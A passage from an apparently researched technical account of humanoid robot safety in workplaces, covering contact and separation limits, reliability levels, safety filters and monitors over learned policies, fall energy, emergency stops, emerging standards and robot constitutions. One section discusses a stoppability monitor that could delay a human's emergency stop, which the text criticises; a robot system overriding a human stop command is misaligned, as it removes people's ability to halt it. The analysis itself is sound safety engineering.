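At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, the robot would exceed every limit in the table. If only a light arm, with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, hits the chest, the permitted speed rises to 0.84 metres per second. Contact limits can therefore protect someone who takes parts from a humanoid standing at a bench, but a robot that walks at a useful speed has to avoid touching people.

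ISO said in the 2016 specification that it expected the limits in the table to change in later editions. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, volunteers began to feel pain below those limits but could bear more than the limits allow. Very few of those who reached their maximum bearable pain had even minor bruises.

The definitions of contact are unclear too. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper about conflicting readings of the specification, finds that when a robot traps someone's hand and lets go almost at once, the contact can count as either transient or quasi-static, and the choice changes the permitted force by a factor of two. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) separates the two by time, with a limit of 280 newtons in the first half second of a clamped contact and 140 newtons afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues report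 that the 2025 edition requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, so they can no longer rely on calculation alone.

### Separation distance

To avoid contact altogether, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. The protective separation distance is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. In the notation of *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), with the two measurement errors combined into one term, it is

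*S*_p = *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r*T*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*.

- *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) is how far the person walks, at speed *v*_h, while the robot reacts (*T*_r) and then brakes (*T*_s).
- *v*_r*T*_r is how far the robot travels, at speed *v*_r, before its brakes take effect.
- *S*_s is how far it travels while braking.
- *C* is how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensors register it.
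- *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.5 seconds, and that *C* and *Z* total 0.2 metres. The required distance is then about 1.7 metres. The table shows how this distance grows if the robot or the person moves at 2.4 metres per second, which is AEON's top speed and a slow run for a person.

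| Distance in metres | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 2.4 m/s, same stopping time | Robot at 2.4 m/s, same braking force | Person at 2.4 m/s, robot at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Robot before braking | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Robot while braking | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Reach and measurement error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.84 | 2.17 |

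The third column of numbers is more realistic for a fast robot, because brakes that take half a second to stop it from 1.5 metres per second take 0.8 seconds from 2.4 metres per second. The last column matters because the usual approach speeds describe walking and arm movements. According to its catalogue entry, CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, the standard on placing safeguards, does not consider running, jumping or falling. A robot set to keep 1.7 metres away would need about half a metre more to stop in time for someone running towards it.

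A fixed arm can stop much faster. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation distance of 0.24 metres for the UR10e, a common arm for work near people, before allowing for reach and error in the person's position. The calculation assumes that the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. A heavy robot walking with a full tote could hardly match that.

Many installations divide the floor into zones in which the robot moves at full speed, slows down or stops, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes. A controller can also adjust the speed continuously. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the distance requirement into a cap on speed. If *S* is the present distance, *a* is the braking rate and *C* now includes measurement error, solving for the robot's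 speed gives

*v*_max = √(*v*_h² + *a*²*T*_r² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT*_r − *v*_h.

With the numbers above, *a* is 3 metres per second squared. The robot may move at 2.5 metres per second when the person is 3 metres away, 1.5 at 1.7 metres, 0.8 at 1 metre and 0.2 at half a metre.

In an aisle 1.5 metres wide, a robot that takes up 0.6 metres and a person who takes up 0.5 can pass with at most 0.4 metres between them. At that distance the speed cap is 0.06 metres per second, so the robot must nearly stop whenever someone walks by. If that happens every minute, the employer can accept a slower robot, widen the aisle or keep people out of it. The last two options remove much of the reason for buying a humanoid.

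The worker kneeling among the bearings was three metres from the robot. Under the cap, the robot could keep walking at 1.5 metres per second until it was within 1.7 metres of her, and would then have to slow down.

### How reliable a safety function must be

A distance limit protects nobody if the equipment enforcing it fails. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning they would not work if needed. Performance level d (PL d) corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) covers the same range on a different scale.

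Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 standard allows the lower levels PL b or SIL 1 only for small robots, whose arms weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 0.25 metres per second. All others need PL d and SIL 2. Digit 5's maximum load weighs about 220 newtons, so the robot falls well outside this small class.

Even at PL d, a large fleet will have some failures. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day run for a total of 16,000 hours daily, so at one dangerous failure per million hours, a safety function would fail somewhere in the fleet about every two months. Someone would get hurt only if they were in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

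Engineers can estimate such low rates for a simple controller without waiting for it to fail. They know how often its relays and processors break, they duplicate critical parts, and they add automatic checks that stop the machine when the duplicates disagree. A learned policy has no comparable list of parts whose failure rates add up to the chance of a wrong movement, so engineers have to run the robot and count the wrong movements.

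Suppose dangerous events occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. After *T* hours without an event, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*T*. A thousand hours without an injury show only that the injury rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours, and this upper bound is 3,000 times the PL d limit of one per million hours. Showing that the rate is below that limit takes about 3 million hours without an event.

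Ten robots working 16 hours a day would need 51 years to collect the evidence. A thousand could in principle do it in about six months, but people would have to work beside them before the evidence existed. Even if nobody was hurt during Digit's 65,000 hours behind barriers, that record would support only an upper limit of about 46 injuries per million hours.

### Letting a simple controller override a complex one

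Robot makers can avoid this problem by giving the policy control only while a much simpler controller can still take over and bring the robot to a safe state. This design, called the Simplex architecture, combines the complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them.

The design works only if it switches from the policy to the simple controller early enough. Suppose the switch checks the robot's distance from people a hundred times a second. At each check, it calculates whether the robot could still stop in time if the policy drove it straight at the nearest person until the next check. If so, the policy keeps control. Otherwise, the simple controller brakes immediately. The boundary is the last point from which braking still works, so the separation distance has to account for reaction time.

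However bad the policy is, it then cannot cause a collision as long as the other parts work. Only the sensors, the switch and the braking system need to meet PL d. In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues for a similar combination of learned perception and a "deterministic safety kernel", although he co-runs 3Laws, a company with a commercial interest in such software.

An earlier version of Digit had a safety controller with functions at PL d, according to heise. Digit 5 relies partly on learned software to detect people, and a PL d rating for the controller does not by itself show that this detection is reliable. NVIDIA says that it and Agility will check Digit's safety-related software and AI components against functional-safety standards before an outside body certifies them.

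### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter takes each command from the policy and makes the smallest change that keeps the robot within its limits. The robot can then change direction slightly, when that is enough, instead of braking to a halt. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary.

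Let the state change according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, *f* describes how the robot moves by itself and *g* describes the effect of the command. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The inequality allows the safety margin to shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the inequality holds at every moment, *h*(*t*) is at least *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), so a robot that starts inside the boundary never crosses it. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's command from those that satisfy the inequality, by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖².

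Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. Let *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance between them in metres, and let α be 1 per second. The inequality then limits the robot's speed towards the person to *d* − 0.5 metres per second. The policy commands a diagonal movement at 1.5 metres per second, with components of 0.9 towards the person and 1.2 sideways.

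For example, a robot may be commanded to move at 0.9 metres per second towards a person and 1.2 metres per second sideways. When the person is 2 metres away, the limit on speed towards them is 1.5 metres per second, so the filter does not change the command. At 1.2 metres, the limit is 0.7, so the filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.7 and keeps the full sideways speed. At 0.5 metres, the filter removes all motion towards the person, but the robot can still move past. If the person is 0.7 metres away and walking towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second, the limit becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second.

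This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a real robot, *h* must also subtract the braking distance, as the speed cap above does. The robot must also always be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. A robot with its back against a rack cannot retreat, so the engineer has to make sure it slows down before it gets into that position.

### Whether these limits make distribution shift harmless

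If such a filter has a correct model of the robot and correct measurements of where people are, distribution shift no longer matters for preventing collisions. The guarantee holds for every output the policy could produce, including senseless ones, so a kneeling worker or an unfamiliar jacket might delay the robot but could not make it hit anyone. Many of the policy's mistakes would then only cause delays.

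A change in the workplace can also undermine the filter. If oil on the floor halves the robot's braking rate, the distance it needs at 1.5 metres per second grows from 1.7 to about 2.9 metres. A controller still using the dry-floor value would start braking more than a metre too late. Braking can itself be dangerous for a robot that has to keep its balance.

The sensors have a similar weakness. In their detailed analysis of the separation formula, Marvel and Norcross describe a system of external observers built into the robot's work area. A humanoid carries at least some of its sensors, so a rack can hide someone until they step out 0.8 metres away, too close for a robot moving at full speed to stop in time. If learned software detects the people, the safety layer is again exposed to distribution shift. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*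 uses deep learning to locate people and lets the robot speed up when they are far enough away. If such software missed a kneeling person, the filter would calculate correctly but use the wrong distance.

The calculation leaves out some hazards. A robot can stay within every force limit and still burn someone with a hot casting, cut them with a blade, or stack a tote so badly that it falls after the robot has walked away. A box at Digit 5's maximum load of 22.7 kilograms carries about 220 joules after falling one metre, roughly 4,000 times the energy that the contact limit allows for the skull.

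*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) gives some idea of how varied these hazards are. It covers 126 events involving humanoids, collected from research papers, company reports and online videos. Eleven involved dropped objects or tools, nine involved other harm from tools, and 18 involved falls onto a person. Together these make up 30% of the collection, though the sources are too selective to show how common each hazard would be in a factory.

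Engineers have reasonable answers to most of these problems. They can set the braking rate for the worst floor they expect. With the halved rate, the speed cap at 1.7 metres falls from 1.5 to about 0.9 metres per second, but the guarantee still holds on an oily floor. They can slow the robot at every blind corner as if someone were around it. Sharif recommends combining different kinds of sensor and validating them as one system, so that if one misses a person, another may detect them. Engineers can also allow learned detection to make the robot more cautious, but rely on a simpler sensor before letting it speed up.

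Wen proposes looking for early signs of trouble, such as a slipping foot or an unsteady grip. In about 73% of the accidents he coded, two or more signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. His method raises the estimated risk as different signs accumulate and makes the robot more cautious. That could help with falls and dropped loads, which a distance limit does not address. But he demonstrated it only in a simulated fall, and it would need sensors that reliably recognise those signs in places where nobody has tested them.

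For hot loads, blades and falling boxes, the standard relies mainly on the integrator to anticipate the hazards. Hartmann and colleagues note that the assessment now covers workpieces as well as the robot, and that the list of hazards has a separate table for grippers and tools. An integrator who knows that the robot will carry hot castings can require a shield or a wider exclusion zone. This works well for a fixed arm that does one job for years. If an employer buys a humanoid to carry totes and moves it to the castings line the following month, the safety controller will keep enforcing the distance chosen for totes.

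## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

The speed and distance limits above assume that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. Engineers say a machine is in a safe state when it poses no unacceptable risk and stays that way without further control. An arm bolted to the floor reaches a safe state when a switch cuts its power, because brakes in the joints hold it still. A dynamically stable humanoid has no such state while standing, because it falls without power.

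This weakens the emergency stop, one of the oldest forms of human authority over machines. Anyone within reach can press the button without understanding the program, and on most machines it works even if the software has failed, because it interrupts the power. On a legged robot, the button has to start another program that brings the robot to rest, so the person pressing it is relying on software, perhaps just after other software has gone wrong.

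### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

- A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down, then removes it.
- A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

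The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, since a machine that still has power may start moving again if its controls fail. A category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid fall. Category 1 works only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power. Standing still while actively balancing is a category 2 stop, so it can't serve as an emergency stop.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that an earlier version of Digit had a category 1 stop and an emergency stop button. It describes the button as halting all movement immediately. A robot in mid-stride cannot do that and stay upright, so at best the button can begin the stop immediately.

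Once a robot has fallen, leaving the power on can be more dangerous than cutting it. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid lost its remote-control link, fell on its back and kept thrashing its arms and legs, according to Báo Lâm Đồng's *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*. Staff held it down instead of switching it off. A legged robot therefore needs a reliable way to cut its power after a fall, while keeping power for as long as it can stay upright.

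### The energy of a fall

A fall releases energy equal to *mgh*, where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, this is 60 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 530 joules. The true figure is slightly lower, because a robot lying down has its centre of mass perhaps 10 centimetres above the floor. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, so with its centre of mass at the same height it would release about 1,140 joules.

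The contact limits described earlier allow about 1.6 joules for a blow to the chest. A person under a falling robot would not absorb all 530 joules, but even 1% of that energy is more than three times the limit.

The robot also falls fast. If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at 7.3 metres per second (√(3*gL*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is the robot's height). The fall takes about 1.3 seconds from a lean of 5 degrees. Someone watching could step aside, but the worker gathering bearings has her back to the robot.

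Distance limits that ignore falls would not protect a nearby worker. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second that starts braking 1.7 metres from her stops about 1.2 metres away, close enough to hit her if it then falls towards her. Keeping even a walking person out of range of a fall would mean adding the robot's height to the separation distance, which roughly doubles it to 3.5 metres.

Makers of humanoid robots say they know of nobody killed or seriously hurt by one, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. That is only mildly reassuring, because so few of the robots work close to people so far.

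### Sitting, kneeling, collapsing or using wheels

To prevent a fall, Agility has the robot sit. Digit 5 can switch off its motors when it sits, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. This would be a category 1 stop that ends in a safe state, provided the seated posture is stable.

To sit down, the robot needs time, working legs and a clear patch of floor. If sitting takes 1.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time, so the robot has to start early. It must also do something with the tote it is holding, and in the spill example it might sit on loose bearings.

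Kneeling is a shorter movement, and the robot can resume work sooner, but more of its weight stays high. With its centre of mass at 0.6 metres, a 60-kilogram robot could still release about 350 joules if it tipped over. Its hips would also need brakes, or its upper body could fold forward when the power went off.

Neither posture helps much if a leg has failed. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, for that case. Neura's founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it cannot, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This keeps the robot from toppling across an aisle but does not reduce the total energy of the fall. A free drop of 0.9 metres takes 0.43 seconds, about a third as long as toppling, so anyone right beside the robot has less time to move. Joints that resist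 on the way down could slow the drop and absorb some of the energy.

A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robots to keep the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint.

A wheeled robot that brakes safely when empty can tip over when it carries a load. It tips forward if it brakes harder than *gb*/*h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *b* is the horizontal distance from there to the front wheels. A 100-kilogram robot with *h* = 0.4 metres and *b* = 0.3 metres can brake at up to 7.4 metres per second squared. If it holds a 20-kilogram box two metres up and 0.6 metres in front of its own centre of mass, *h* rises to 0.67 metres and *b* shrinks to 0.2 metres, so the limit falls to 2.9. The braking rate of 3 used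 in the earlier examples would then tip it over. The robot therefore has to move more slowly when it carries a load high, or lower the load before it moves.

With that precaution, a robot on a stable base can use an ordinary emergency stop, because it stays where it is when someone cuts the power. On a flat factory floor, this seems better than any of the legged solutions. Legs are easier to justify where there are steps or kerbs. A robot that balances on two wheels also falls when it loses power, so wheels alone are not enough.

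### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Even a well-designed stop can fail if it begins at the wrong moment, such as when the robot is leaning over a conveyor, holding an object or standing on a slippery floor. Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University makes this point in *Knowing Their Limits*, an account by the university's Robotics Institute of her laboratory's work with Siemens. The project produced a monitor that continually estimates whether the robot could stop safely from its current state.

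Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start from a fixed fallback, a behaviour that takes over from the normal policy when somebody presses stop or a fault occurs. Their fallback brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. For a state *x*, they define

*V*(*x*) is the probability that the fallback, started from *x*, brings the robot to this stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit.

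The robot is safely stoppable in state *x* if *V*(*x*) is at least some chosen threshold. A better fallback makes more states stoppable. Holding the stance still requires power, so operators would have to secure the robot, for example by attaching it to a support harness, before switching it off.

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a machine with dozens of joints, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded the robot's states as it worked, recreated them in a simulator, started the fallback from each one and labelled the result safe or unsafe. The robot can stop easily at most moments in a task, and samples from those moments do little to improve the network. The researchers therefore trained it in rounds, each time sampling more densely where the previous version had made its largest errors. In simulation, a network trained on 7,339 samples chosen this way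 recognised 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 89.2% for one trained on 12,564 evenly spaced samples from the same number of runs.

The physical robot was a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid just over 1.2 metres tall. It took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. The researchers tested the monitor on five runs kept out of training. For each of three thresholds, the table compares the monitor's errors on these runs with its errors in simulation.

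| Test | Missed alarms, % of unsafe states | False alarms, % of safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 0.6 | 38.0 |
| Simulation, middle threshold | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Simulation, least cautious threshold | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| Five runs of the physical robot | 5.9 | 30.0 |

The monitor missed about as many unsafe states on the physical robot as it did in simulation at the middle threshold, but it raised nearly five times as many false alarms. Sun and colleagues consider this caution desirable because a missed alarm can do far more harm than an unnecessary stop. That is reasonable up to a point, but if one state in ten were unsafe, about three quarters of the warnings would be false, and operators might start ignoring them.

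The physical test relied on the simulator to decide whether each recorded state was safe, so the 5.9% measures disagreement with the simulator, not how often a real stop would have gone wrong. Most unsafe labels came from an arm hitting something while the legs stood still, so the results provide little evidence about falls. The sample is also small, because there were only five runs and the states within each run resemble one another.

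The monitor can also become less reliable when conditions differ from its training. When the researchers raised the simulated floor friction beyond its usual range, the monitor detected 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. With more grip, feet that would normally slip a little stayed in place, and the robot tipped over them.

For now, the monitor helps a human operator, who can move the robot to a better place before stopping it. An integrator could also use the monitor to find the points in a task where the robot stops badly, then change the layout.

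Sun and colleagues also suggest letting the monitor trigger the fallback early or discourage triggering it too soon. If the monitor could delay a stop, the software would have some authority over the emergency button. Suppose a worker presses the button while the robot is leaning over a conveyor, and the robot keeps moving because the monitor predicts that stopping would cause a collision. The delay might prevent an accident, but it might also cause one if the robot's hand has caught the worker's sleeve. The monitor would have no information about the sleeve unless its training had included such cases.

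### Whether 99% accuracy meets SIL 2

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states meets SIL 2, the reliability level that the 2025 robot standard requires for most industrial robots. That figure comes from the most cautious threshold in simulation, which also gave false alarms in 38% of safe states. In runs on the physical robot, the monitor detected 94.1% of unsafe states.

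Their claim resembles one version of SIL 2. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, lets a SIL 2 function fail in up to one in 100 demands if it is needed no more than once a year. One example is a valve that shuts down a chemical process in a rare emergency. For functions needed more often, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, as given earlier.

A humanoid's monitor would almost certainly belong in the more demanding group, since the G1's risk rose each time it picked up or put down an object. If the monitor had to catch one unsafe state an hour and missed 0.62% of them, it would miss 0.0062 per hour, or 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit. To meet the limit, unsafe states could occur no more than once every 6,200 hours, or about once a year at 16 hours a day. A miss does harm only if a stop begins at that moment, so the rate of dangerous failures would be lower,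 but by an unknown factor.

SIL 2 also applies to the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer and the motors that carry out the stop. The manufacturer has to show how often the hardware fails and what it did to prevent design errors in the software. Accuracy on a set of test states is only part of that evidence. The monitor may still reduce risk, but the published results do not support a SIL 2 rating.

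### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard yet covers a legged robot losing its balance in a factory. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, which contains the proposal for a new standard, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

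The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers dynamically stable industrial mobile robots. They may have legs, wheels or another way of moving, and any number of arms. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers significant hazards during intended use and misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid folding napkins in a hotel restaurant. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, although a robot is just as heavy and can fall just as easily when an operator controls it. A robot that a remote operator steers only when it gets stuck would apparently still be covered. It excludes hazards from freezer work and from loads such as molten metal or acid too.

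Part 1 covers the robot. ISO plans a second part on integration, which would presumably need to address whether a particular aisle has enough room for a robot to sit down or fall. Until that part exists, integrators will have to decide that without a dedicated standard.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The manufacturer Agility proposed developing such a standard, and the component supplier Novanta belongs to the working group. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes a standard that aims to set safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. A standard written that way could require a safe stop without specifying whether the robot should sit, kneel or stay on wheels.

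In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft open for comment, and it still needed a wider ISO vote and final approval. Publication is due around May 2028. Digit 5 should be on general sale by then, so customers may be using it near people before the standard is published.

A standard also needs agreed tests, and a study group at the engineering association IEEE found these missing. The group of more than 60 people published its final report in September 2025. According to Oitzman's summary, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (2025), the group called for measures of stability, methods for testing them, and rules for how a robot should respond when it starts to fall. It also asked for a way to classify humanoids and for guidance on how they interact with people.

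The group's leader, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, ranks stability as the main safety concern. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he proposes that bodies such as ASTM and IEEE define how to measure stability, while ISO and others specify how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable. The two tasks depend on each other, because a rule that a robot must withstand a push means little until a test specifies how hard the push is, where it lands and what the robot is carrying. Without such a test, buyers have no common basis for comparing Neura's controlled collapse with Agility's seated stop.

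## Rules about tasks and context

A robot that keeps its distance from people and stops without falling can still carry away a batch that an inspector has put on hold, or stack boxes in front of a fire exit. Limits on force, speed and distance don't prevent either mistake, because neither brings the robot near anyone. To prevent these mistakes, someone has to limit which tasks the robot may do, with which objects and in what circumstances.

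### Can, told to, may and should

When the bearings spill, the robot is able to walk around the kneeling worker. It has been told to take the tote to the conveyor, and its limits permit it to walk towards her at 1.5 metres per second until it is 1.7 metres away. Even so, the wise choice, meaning what a careful person who understood the situation would do, is probably to wait until she has finished.

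In *ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that the robot industry often treats ability as permission. They describe a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot may be able to fetch the insulin, but it isn't permitted to give medication there, even when a resident asks. It should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the request.

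A robot's limits can also forbid a wise action. Suppose a shelf has fallen on a worker's leg and the robot is strong enough to lift the shelf, but it isn't allowed to lift anything close to a person. Somebody would have to decide whether to suspend that limit. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu et al., 2026) says that designers of humanoids must ask whether the robot should act and under whose authority, as well as whether it can act safely.

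Eide and Holt propose granting permission separately for each combination of robot, kind of task and site. The same machine could then have wide freedom in a warehouse and very little in a care home, and hours of good work in the warehouse would not count as evidence for the care home. In one example, a robot needs 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows a single intervention. This is weak evidence, because by the 3/*T* rule used earlier for safety functions, even 400 hours with no intervention would show only that the rate is below about 0.75 per 100 hours. Supporting the figure of 0.25 would take 1,200 hours with no intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds are proposals that nobody has validated.

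### From a description of use to a limit

Manufacturers and integrators set most limits on a robot's tasks and context by describing how people will use it. The *intended use* is the use the manufacturer has described in the instructions and assessed for risk. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the manufacturer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The *approved operating conditions* are the places, tasks, loads, speeds and human presence covered by the assessment of a particular deployment. The table gives an invented example of each for a robot that carries totes.

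| Description | Example | Limit it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The robot carries closed totes of up to 20 kg | It refuses heavier loads and other objects |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A worker hangs a coat over its cameras | It stops when a camera goes dark |
| Approved operating conditions | It works in aisles 1 to 6, on a dry floor, among trained staff | It stays inside a mapped area, and a supervisor takes it out of service when the floor is wet |

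A robot can stay within its intended use and still operate outside its approved conditions. For example, an employer might send the tote robot to aisle 7, where visitors walk through. The manufacturer's instructions may allow this, but nobody has assessed that aisle.

The intended use also carries legal duties, so manufacturers have a reason to word it carefully. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to a separate learned policy. Its documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to apply the model to safety-critical work, including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, this excludes most work by a heavy humanoid near people.

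### The foreseeability problem

All of these descriptions depend on someone thinking ahead, which leads to a simple argument:

1. A risk assessment sets limits for hazards that someone has foreseen.
2. A general-purpose robot will meet hazards that nobody foresaw.
3. Therefore, a risk assessment cannot list every action that the robot may and may not carry out.

The first premise is true, but it is a smaller concession than it seems, because an assessor can foresee a kind of hazard without foreseeing the specific event. An assessor can require the robot to stop before it reaches a person without having imagined a worker kneeling among bearings.

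The second premise is stronger the more general the robot is. It is weak for a robot that moves one kind of tote in one cell, and much stronger for one that runs a general model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), for example, describes a model that covers a wide range of tasks and scenes and several types of robot. Suppose a robot has 20 kinds of action, 500 objects and 40 places. That makes 400,000 combinations, without counting differences in who is standing nearby. An assessor who spent one minute on each would need more than three years of full-time work.

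The conclusion therefore holds for a general-purpose robot, but mainly for hazards that depend on what an object is or what is happening around it, because a controller can measure distance without that information.

### Narrowing the task, or forbidding whatever is not listed

Companies today mostly handle the problem by narrowing the robot's task, as with Digit and its totes. This makes the robot less flexible, but it is currently the most defensible choice for a robot near people. Surprises can still happen, as when the bearings spilled during an ordinary tote job.

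An employer could instead list several jobs the robot may do and forbid everything else. The tote robot would then refuse a worker's request to steady a ladder, even if nobody had thought of ladders when writing the list. Software can check some rules of this kind exactly. *VASO* (2026) expresses rules for a ground robot in formal logic, and one of them requires the robot to stop at the next step whenever it observes a person. Like a distance limit, this rule depends on detecting the person.

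A list of permitted tasks can allow too much. "Carry totes to the conveyor" covers a tote that is leaking acid, unless somebody has added an exception. A list can also forbid too much, because it may not include moving a tote out of the way of a stretcher. A robot that refuses every unlisted action still has to do something, even if it only stands in the aisle holding a tote.

A single list of rules also doesn't suit every site. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to keep working near people. They propose giving the robot general rules and letting a model work out how they apply.

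### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that engineers add before each request to a model. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind use constitutions for what they call semantic safety, which covers common-sense constraints too numerous to list, such as not placing a soft toy on a hot stove. They generated the rules together with the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions about these constraints.

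The researchers started with stills from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The model then invented several contexts for the new picture and wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. For example, grasping the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but it is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table. In the same step, the model wrote rules against the undesirable actions, including one that forbids the robot ever to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

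The researchers based other questions on ethical dilemmas and on reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments. People then voted on whether instructions were undesirable, which gave 1,140 labels to score against.

To turn a long list of rules into a constitution, a model goes through them one by one, adding only those that the constitution does not already cover and that create no ethical conflict. The model can then amend each rule by inventing a case in which it gives a bad result, rewriting it to handle that case, and repeating. For the rule "never lift anything close to a person", the model might invent a case in which a worker's leg is pinned under a shelf, then add an exception for freeing trapped people.

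To score a constitution, the researchers gave a model (Gemini 1.5 Pro for the main results) the rules, a description of the context, an instruction and, for some questions, a picture. They asked the model whether the instruction violated the constitution and counted a yes as judging the instruction undesirable. The score is the share of the model's judgements that match the human labels, so random guessing would score about 50%.

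Each constitution was scored twice. In the second run, the model was told to reverse its sense of good and bad but still obey the constitution, which gives an idea of how much the written rules contribute on their own. The table shows some of the results.

| Constitution | Length, characters | Normal model, % | Model with reversed values, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
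| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

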